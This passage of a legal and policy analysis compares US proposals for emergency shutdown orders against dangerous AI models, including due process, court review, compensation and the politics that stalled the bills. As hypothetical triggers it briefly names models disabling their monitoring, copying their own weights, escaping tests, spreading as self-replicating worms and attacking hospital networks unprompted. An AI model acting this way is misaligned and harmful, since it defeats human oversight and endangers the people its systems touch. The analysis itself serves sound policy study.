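That dispute didn't involve a behavioral trigger, but a vague one would have given a hostile official a more convenient justification. The Kill Switch Act's phrase about pursuing an unintended goal is therefore too broad. Its specific examples are much better, because a court can check whether a model disabled its monitoring or gained access to its own weights.

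Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a listed behavior and a credible path from it to serious harm, without requiring proof that 50 deaths are imminent. It could also require officials to explain why they aren't acting against other companies whose models behaved the same way. A brief restriction could require less evidence than a long shutdown, which fits the calculation above.

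The Kill Switch Act's testing exemption also needs narrower wording, because it covers all structured testing. The FRONTIER Act's definition of reportable deception excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". Using that phrase in the Kill Switch Act would let officials act when a model escapes from a test that was meant to measure something else.

### Once the weights have been copied

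A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Thieves could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in roughly 13 minutes, so a developer could meet the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline and still tell Commerce about the theft long after the copying was done.

Turning off the developer's service at that point wouldn't stop the stolen copy. It could even help the thieves, because security teams might be using the same model to defend their networks. Under the cost rule, the shutdown would prevent almost no loss but cost just as much.

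Officials could do more by targeting the computers that run the copy. A large model needs expensive chips, and a cloud company can cut off a customer if it knows what the customer is running. Sobel's amendment would have allowed something like this in Britain for publicly available systems. An order under the FRONTIER Act normally wouldn't bind a thief's cloud provider, because the provider isn't working with the developer.

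Published weights create the same problem on a larger scale. The FRONTIER Act counts computing for the original training together with later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tuned a published frontier model could arguably become a frontier developer itself, and the Secretary could then send it an order. But officials would have to find each company and make a separate case against it, and many people who download a model are anonymous or live abroad.

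The best time for the government to act is before a developer releases a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act lists such a release among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If the assessment showed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could forbid the release while the developer still held the only copy. After a release, even control over cloud companies might not be enough. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centers.

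## How long orders last, and who can overturn them

An emergency order takes effect before anyone outside the government has tested the evidence for it, so a developer's main protections have to come afterward, through an expiry date, a hearing or court review. The table compares the five American proposals with the most published detail. "Not reported" means published accounts of a proposal don't mention the safeguard.

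| Safeguard | 2024 model bill | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration limit | Two or six months without the President (accounts differ); one year with a declaration | None | 45 days provisional, 90 days final | Up to the judge | No fixed limit reported; ends with the imminent danger |
| Renewal | By Congress only, after the year | Not needed | 90 days at a time, without limit, on a new finding | Up to the judge | Not reported |
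| Sunset clause | Not reported | None | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Burden of proof | The official "deems" the action necessary | Not specified | On the Secretary at the hearing, on the developer in court | On the government | Officials need strong evidence |
| Reconsideration | No separate appeal reported | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; silence is a refusal | Request a hearing within 10 days, decision within 30 more; can also apply for rescission | Ask the judge to change the injunction | Not reported |
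| Stay | Not reported | Petition doesn't suspend the order; no rule for the court | Only if the judge finds the order unlawful | Model stays on until the judge rules | Only if a court grants a temporary injunction |
| Court and deadline | General law, presumably | D.C. Circuit; file within 60 days | D.C. district court, after a final order; schedule within 10 days | D.C. district court, before any shutdown | Court not named |
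| Report to Congress | Not reported | Yes, with no deadline | Within 3 days, plus twice-yearly reports | Not reported | Does not apply |
| Compensation | In the 2025 revision | None | None | Not reported | Not reported |

The SAFE AI Act outline promises due process but doesn't specify how long orders would last or who could overturn them. The Sanders-Casar pause involves no orders that would need renewing, and it ends when the new department is ready.

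### When the order ends and when the power ends

The Kill Switch Act has neither a duration limit nor a sunset clause. The FRONTIER Act limits how long each order lasts, but the power to issue orders doesn't expire. No proposal in the table is known to have a sunset clause. Such a clause would make Congress review how officials had used the power.

A sunset clause that ends the power after perhaps five years would suit a field that changes this quickly. But Congress might let the power lapse through neglect, as it did in January with the 2015 law on sharing cyberthreat information. The clause should at least let existing orders run to their own expiry dates, so that a dangerous model doesn't come back online because Congress missed a deadline.

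### Shutting down first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. In an emergency, officials may act first if a prompt hearing follows. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), when coal companies challenged a law that let federal officials halt surface mining immediately if it created an imminent danger. The Court upheld the law because Congress had described the danger that justified a halt, and a company could get a decision on temporary relief within five days and then go to court. The companies pointed to cases in which inspectors had been wrong, but the Court considered only whether the procedure was fair.

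*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed a longer wait. Regulators had suspended an Iowa bank president after a grand jury indicted him, and the law required a decision within 90 days of his request for a hearing. The Court accepted the delay partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. It also warned that a long enough delay would be unconstitutional.

The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit on deciding a hearing request is well within what *Mallen* allowed, but the Secretary doesn't need anything like an indictment before signing an order. A referral from an independent verification organization would help fill that gap.

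The Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to a due process challenge. The Secretary has five days to answer a petition, as in *Hodel*, but can refuse it by not responding. The draft doesn't require the department to show the company any evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site, and the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The same court would hear challenges under the Kill Switch Act and might well recognize the same right.

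The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified material. A Secretary who relied on an intercepted message from a foreign spy agency might have to hand it over or argue the case without it. Congress could solve this problem by letting lawyers with security clearances see the secret evidence.

### Three gaps in the FRONTIER Act's court review

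A judge can normally suspend a government order if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let a court suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful, so a judge would have to decide nearly the whole case before giving the developer temporary relief.

Provisional orders leave a larger gap, because courts ordinarily can't review them until a final order follows. A Secretary with a weak case could shut down a company's best model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge.

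The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to Section 8 itself or to the Secretary's structure or authority. It doesn't clearly cover a company's claim that the Secretary used a valid power to retaliate against it for criticizing the President. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a court might hear the claim anyway.

These limits may be constitutional. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress bar courts from suspending wartime price controls before a final ruling. But Congress could close all three gaps in a few lines by restoring the usual test for a stay, allowing review of lapsed provisional orders, and naming retaliation claims in the exception.

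### When the government would have to pay

The government must pay for private property that it takes for public use. Whether it would owe a developer anything depends on what it did with the model's weights.

A suspension leaves the weights with the company, so a court deciding whether it was a taking that requires compensation would consider the size of the loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the government's reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. A 45-day suspension for public safety would rarely qualify as one.

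If the government instead took the weights away, it might have to pay for them. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over, and taking custody of a company's only copy of its weights looks similar. If officials took a copy and left the company its own, the company could rely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which treats trade secrets as property. The government would have the best case for paying nothing if it destroyed the weights because they endangered the public. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for them because they carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards. Under these cases, the seizure power in the 2024 model bill would have cost the government most when it wanted to keep the model for itself.

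Congress could also choose to compensate developers when the Constitution doesn't require it. A developer whose model earns $30 billion a year would lose about $820 million if the model were offline for ten days. If the government had to pay that much after every mistaken order, officials might hesitate in a real emergency. Paying only when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis would be a better compromise, though it would do little for customers who lost a service they needed.

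### Speech and retaliation

The First Amendment probably wouldn't prevent an order in a real emergency. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so a developer could challenge a ban on publishing its weights as a prior restraint, which judges rarely allow. An order that stops a model from attacking hospital networks concerns conduct and would be much easier to defend. A developer's First Amendment argument is strongest when officials are punishing it for its opinions. According to Faegre Drinker, Anthropic tried to keep the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, then criticized the Pentagon's position in the press. The company argued that its supply-chain designation was retaliation, and Judge Rita Lin agreed when she granted the preliminary injunction in March. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case,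 also calls the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation.

### Why Congress can't simply cancel an order

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a bill cannot let Congress cancel an emergency order by its own vote alone. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives reversed the decision on its own, using a power in immigration law. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the President, who can veto it.

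The same rule governs declared emergencies. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that Congress now needs a veto-proof majority to end one, which Justice Neil Gorsuch has called "a one-way ratchet". In 2019, Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

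Congress can get around *Chadha* by making orders lapse unless a new law extends them. Under the 2024 model bill, the President's emergency would end after one year unless Congress passed such a law. This works better for long periods than short ones, because Congress can rarely pass a contested law in 45 days, and a minority of senators could let a dangerous model back into use by blocking the vote.

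The two House bills instead require reports. The FRONTIER Act would require that four congressional committees receive each order within three days and, within seven days of an order ending, be told that it ended and why. The committees couldn't cancel an order, but they could call the Secretary to testify before a provisional order expired.

### How aviation handles it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately if it finds that an emergency exists and safety requires it. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review the emergency finding. The board must rule within five days. If it finds no emergency, the FAA's order goes on hold while the appeal continues. The board has 60 days to decide the appeal itself, and the losing side can go to a federal appeals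 court.

The Kill Switch Act also gives a company 48 hours to petition and the government five days to answer, so it may be modeled on the aviation law. But it omits that law's best feature, which is that a pilot's petition goes to another agency that can suspend the order. An AI company's petition would go back to the Secretary who signed the order.

An outside AI board could also start by deciding only whether the order can wait for a full hearing. That is much easier to decide in five days than whether the model is dangerous.

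The FAA can also ground a whole type of aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Many other countries had acted first, which suggests that officials who have the power won't always use it promptly. The grounding lasted 20 months. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, a shutdown that long would need a provisional order, a final order and at least six renewals. That much paperwork is tolerable for keeping a major product off the market, and each renewal would make the government explain why the product still wasn't safe.

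### How an official could abuse the power

Suppose a President wants to punish an AI company that has refused a military contract. The Commerce Secretary, whom he can fire at any time, signs a provisional order that cites a secret assessment, and the company's best model goes offline that day. Its customers start moving to a rival. The company can't bring an ordinary lawsuit for up to 45 days, so it accepts the contract and the Secretary lifts the order. No judge sees the evidence, and every other developer learns that refusing a contract could get its model shut down.

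Some of this resembles what happened in June, when there was no emergency statute. The government didn't publish the order against Anthropic, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A bipartisan group of House members asked the administration whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. When the government keeps its reasons secret, outsiders have a hard time telling punishment from caution. Both sides agreed that a jailbreak existed, so none of this proves that Commerce meant to punish Anthropic.

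Even an order issued in good faith could last too long. A Secretary who lifts an order takes the blame if the model later does harm, while renewing it carries little risk for the Secretary. Under the FRONTIER Act, each renewal counts as a new final order, so the company may have to sue again every 90 days, before a judge who defers to the Secretary each time. Declared national emergencies can last for decades. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

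Congress could once have solved this by giving the power to an independent commission, but the Supreme Court largely closed off that option on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court voted 6 to 3 to strike down the law that let a President fire members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind such protections (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

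Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, don't hold executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Ordering a company to switch off its product is plainly an executive act, so an AI commission with that power almost certainly couldn't have the same independence. A board that only hears appeals, as the NTSB does in certificate cases, has a better argument for independence, but Congress could be certain of it only with federal judges.

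### What each protection costs in speed

A judge's approval before a shutdown is the best protection against a vindictive official, and Anthropic's draft requires it. This step adds perhaps a day when the danger is obvious and weeks when experts disagree. Reuters reported in September that Senate negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts in blocking a model's release, but they hadn't settled the structure.

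**A short expiry date** doesn't slow the initial order, because the official can still act immediately. It adds work later, when the people studying the model also have to prepare a renewal. It also does little to stop a Secretary who is determined to renew, unless a judge has to approve the renewal.

**An exclusivity clause.** This could cost hours if another agency finds the danger first and has to persuade Commerce to act.

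An independent evaluator's finding could support an AI order as the grand jury's indictment supported the suspension in *Mallen*. But testing a model can take weeks, and a small laboratory may have no evaluator who knows its systems. Congress could avoid most of the delay by letting the order take effect first and requiring the finding within 10 days. The finding should serve as evidence, without giving the evaluator a veto, because courts may object to a private company controlling a government power.

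### The first ten days

Suppose that on a Monday morning, officials have good evidence that a commercial model is breaking into hospital networks without being instructed to. The danger is large enough to meet the test in both House bills and Anthropic's draft. The developer says it has already fixed the problem and contests the shutdown as soon as it can. In the table, the injunction is assumed to follow ordinary federal court procedure.

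| Day | Homeland Security order | Commerce order | Court injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Secretary consults two officials and signs; model goes off | Secretary signs a provisional order without notice; model goes off | Commerce makes its determination and lawyers draft the case; model stays on |
| 1 | Developer petitions the Secretary | Developer requests a hearing and applies for rescission | Judge hears the lawyers and grants a temporary restraining order; model goes off |
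| 3 | Petition pending | Deadline for sending the order to Congress | Both sides gather evidence |
| 6 | Deadline for the Secretary's answer; silence is a refusal | Hearing and rescission requests pending | Both sides gather evidence |
| 7 | Developer asks the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order | Both requests pending | Experts file written testimony |
| 10 | Court may have ruled on the suspension | Rescission answer due by day 15, hearing decision by day 31; no ordinary court review yet | Judge prepares to hear the request for a longer injunction |

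The developer could reach a judge sooner under the Homeland Security order by going to court without first petitioning the Secretary. The U.S. Congress draft of the Kill Switch Act doesn't require a petition, and federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it. Petitioning first could delay the developer by most of a week, because the D.C. Circuit usually won't hear a company's challenge while the agency is still considering that company's petition.

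The injunction lets the attacks continue for an extra day, but a judge looks at the evidence on day 1. The Commerce order doesn't require anyone outside the executive branch to have ruled on it by day 10. But if the judge refused the restraining order, the model could keep attacking hospitals for weeks while the two sides argued.

Anthropic's June framework suggests a provisional power that would avoid both problems. The Secretary could shut the model down on Monday, and the order would end the following Monday unless a judge extended it.

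## Why no American emergency authority has been enacted

No American proposal for an emergency power over AI models had become law by December 2, 2026. The most likely reason is that President Trump opposes binding rules for AI developers, and his party's leaders control the schedule in both houses of Congress until January. Disputes over state laws, committees and the right remedy have kept supporters from uniting behind one bill, but they don't fully explain why no bill has had a floor vote.

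### Where the bills stood

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Both versions of the superintelligence ban were also in committee that month, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

Two year-end measures could still have included an emergency power. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes the annual defense authorization bill as still under negotiation. Congress had to pass some form of government funding by December 11, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Published accounts of the defense negotiations mention limits on chip exports but no power to stop an AI model.

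The Senate came closest to acting on September 16, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would make developers build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it, so it wouldn't have created a government emergency power. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the request by objecting, which any single senator can do. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Because the Senate never voted, the episode gives little evidence of how many senators support a kill switch.

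### The shortage of time

Sponsors introduced the two main House bills on July 23, a little over three months before the midterm elections. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought an AI bill was impossible before the election and probably impossible in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Senators in both parties told the Associated Press much the same. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Florida Republican Rick Scott, who listed election security and a budget among the unfinished business and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

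Four months is short for a major law, but Congress can move faster when its leaders want it to. In 2024, Congress took seven weeks to pass the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face an American ban. In September 2026, Shelley Moore Capito and other senators introduced a data center permitting bill. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on November 9, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

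In December 2024, Romney's bill had already proposed a federal power to block dangerous models, so Congress also had more than four months to consider the basic idea. The short time since July explains why committees hadn't finished their ordinary work on that month's bills, but not why nobody in the leadership tried to speed them up.

### Committees and the House floor

The two July bills went to three House committees between them, each with its own chair, staff and priorities. That makes it harder to combine the bills, for instance by giving the FRONTIER Act the off switch and subpoena power it lacks.

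But committees had approved 11 other AI bills by mid-September, and none had reached the House floor, Saxena reports. Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders decide what the House votes on. In September, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026).

House members can force a vote without the Speaker's support if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. In the outgoing Congress, some Republicans would have to sign against their leaders' wishes. The procedure is also slow, because the petition normally waits seven legislative days after the last signature, and the Speaker then has up to two more to schedule the vote.

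### The fight over state laws

Congress was arguing about whether to preempt state AI laws well before the emergency bills appeared. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

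Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

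The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing that provision, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

The sponsors of a broad AI bill therefore face a difficult choice over whether to override stronger state laws. If they do, they lose Democrats such as Lieu, who told Bloomberg Government in November that he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. If they don't, technology companies lose much of what they wanted from a federal law, and Trahan may lose Obernolte, her Republican partner.

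However, the dispute has little to do with emergency powers. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the June letter, wants states to keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Congress could satisfy both sides on this point by passing the FRONTIER Act's emergency power without its limits on state law.

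The dispute over preempting state law explains much of the FRONTIER Act's trouble in November but little about the other bills. Paul objected to the breadth of Kennedy's bill, and the preemption dispute has not centered on the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Opposition from the White House

The administration's policy is to ask developers to cooperate, without requiring them to. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited companies to have the government measure their models' advanced cyber capabilities. Companies could also give the government access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

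On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Its reported terms don't let an official order a shutdown.

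Trump has also spoken against binding rules. Axios reported in September that he considered a "strong and smart" president the only guardrail AI needs. After signing the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

The President's administration opposes standing rules, but it is evidently willing to stop a model when it chooses to. In June his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would take away some of that freedom, so a President who thinks older laws already give him enough power has little reason to sign the bill.

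There is some evidence from Utah that White House opposition can stop AI bills. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had no opposition in a House committee but died in the Senate, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. This doesn't prove that the letter caused the bill to fail, though it was probably important in a Republican-controlled legislature. Republican voters didn't seem to mind Fiefia's position, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

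Republican leaders in Congress don't follow Trump on every AI question. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson supports adding chip export restrictions to the defense bill, even though the administration had approved sales to Chinese companies. He took that position after a scandal over Nvidia and Chinese access to its chips. No comparable scandal has yet led him to hold a vote on a domestic shutdown power.

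### Industry money and industry support

The AI industry has given campaign money to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donations were for AI policy in general, so they don't show how much anyone spent for or against an emergency power.

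Federal lobbying disclosures are similarly limited. Companies must report their total lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported each bill or how much they spent on it.

Technology companies lobby hard for a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions. In May, the group asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

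Some of the largest developers have asked for more restraint. In September, Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Stanciuc quotes Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's first chief of staff, who said he had "never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation". But a company can support regulation and still resist the version that would burden it most. Anthropic's draft, for instance, would let the government stop a model only with a judge's approval.

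The industry probably influences what the bills contain more than whether Congress acts. The FRONTIER Act includes preemption partly because companies want it. Industry opposition does not seem to be the only obstacle to the emergency bills, since even Anthropic's draft had not found a sponsor by early December.

### What advocates and voters want

On the day Kennedy's bill failed, 20 organizations and five individuals sent the Senate's two party leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). They wrote that a federal framework should at least include binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to set stricter rules. They didn't ask for a power to shut down a model.

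This reflected the organizations' priorities more than a rejection of emergency powers. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, had backed the Kill Switch Act in July. Binding standards would also help prevent emergencies.

Still, senators heard several different requests that week. Kennedy wanted a switch that companies would control, the coalition wanted standards and audits, and Sanders was promoting his ban and holding a briefing with AI researchers. More proposals have followed. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a "SAFE AI Act" for testing models, which is separate from the House outline of the same name. Lawmakers can support AI safety by sponsoring any of these without taking a position on emergency shutdowns.

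The division probably makes a majority for one bill slower to build. But it does little to explain why there has been no vote, because none of these groups can keep a bill off the floor.

Lack of public support isn't a good explanation either. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants to slow the AI race, cites a poll in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. He also reports that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Wiblin doesn't name the pollsters, but the results fit the other surveys that supporters of the bills have cited.

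Voters who are concerned about AI don't necessarily support an emergency power. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Many communities voted on measures to restrict data centers, and Landes attributes support for those measures mostly to utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A politician could respond to those voters by making data centers pay more for electricity, without regulating frontier models.

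### The votes a bill would need

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that the party would have 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to 173, a count that omits three House seats. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. Those 262 votes would match a Democratic win in all three seats, but they don't confirm it, because the party's non-voting delegates can also take part in that ballot.

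Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and without them a minority can prevent a final vote. Congress can override a presidential veto with two-thirds of those voting in each house. The table is based on every seat being filled, every member voting and every Democrat supporting the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats in January | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
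| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

It may be possible to win over four Republican senators. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders on AI in their party, and their three votes would bring the total to 59. But Kennedy wants companies to control the switch, so he might not vote to give that power to Homeland Security or Commerce.

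Overriding a veto would be much harder, since it would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and up to 18% of House Republicans. Wiblin suggests there might be supermajorities for "kill switches", incident reporting and whistleblower protections. A supermajority is more plausible for requiring an off switch than for letting the government order its use. Agreement on the requirement could still be useful, because Congress would then only have to decide whether to give the government that power.

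The election gives Democratic leaders control of the House and Senate floors from January, so they will be responsible if an emergency bill doesn't get a House vote. The main obstacles will then become Trump's veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule.

### Places that did legislate

The European Union's AI Act took about three years to pass, which gives some support to the idea that Congress needed more time. But the European Commission had proposed the law itself, so the executive that would enforce it wanted it to pass. A disaster can push reluctant leaders to act, but the Act passed before any AI catastrophe, which counts against Warner's view of Congress, as quoted by Stanciuc, that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

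In Britain, members of Parliament could add a shutdown power to a bill already under consideration, and they didn't have to settle a dispute over state laws. The government still didn't support the idea in either house.

California is the closest comparison because its political system is a smaller version of the national one and many of the same companies operate there. Its legislature passed SB 1047 within a single year, despite industry opposition, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. After the incidents of 2026, his own administration recommended a stronger power, and lawmakers began drafting bills. The industry had just as strong a local presence in both years, and the main change was in the governor's position.

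The executive's attitude is therefore the explanation that best fits these comparisons, but time also matters, and a few cases can't rule out the other causes. Executive support doesn't guarantee a strong law, as South Korea's very small fines show.

### Lieu's attempt to pass his bill by January

Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that Congress needed to get the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year". On November 9, he was still saying it could pass in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, but he doesn't take it up until January. By then his bill will have lapsed and he will have to reintroduce it.

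*Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, counted 10 remaining legislative days on December 1. The defense and funding bills will probably take most of them. A discharge petition could take nine of the ten even if 218 members signed it immediately, and the Senate would still have to act.

The defense bill is the more realistic route because Congress passes it every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. Leaders of both parties can also add provisions during the final negotiations. Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding chip restrictions, but no published account shows them agreeing to add the Kill Switch Act. The Act could also be added to a funding bill, though lawmakers who want to avoid a government shutdown usually try to keep new disputes out of it.

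Trump might veto even a defense bill. He vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal legal protections for internet companies, and Congress overrode him. If this year's bill included an emergency AI power and he vetoed it, enacting it would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A bill could also fail if it reaches the President too late. He normally has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns during that time and he does nothing, the bill dies and Congress can't override him. The current Congress ends on January 3, so a bill that reached Trump after about December 22 could fail this way.

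### Who would write the bill in 2027

The new Democratic majority hasn't decided which committee will lead on AI. As recently as October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel on AI, a temporary committee that could work across the usual committee jurisdictions. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

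Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, has named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* also reports her concern that politics could make AI the hardest of the three. Her committee shares the FRONTIER Act with Energy and Commerce, while Lieu's bill would probably go back to Homeland Security.

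Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a position on the idea of a joint committee.

A select panel could compare the rival proposals and produce a single draft. But such panels often can't approve legislation, so the House would have to give this one that power or rely on the regular committees. Relying on the regular committees can still be quick. The leaders of a select committee on China introduced the TikTok bill in March 2024, and Energy and Commerce approved it two days later, 50 to 0.
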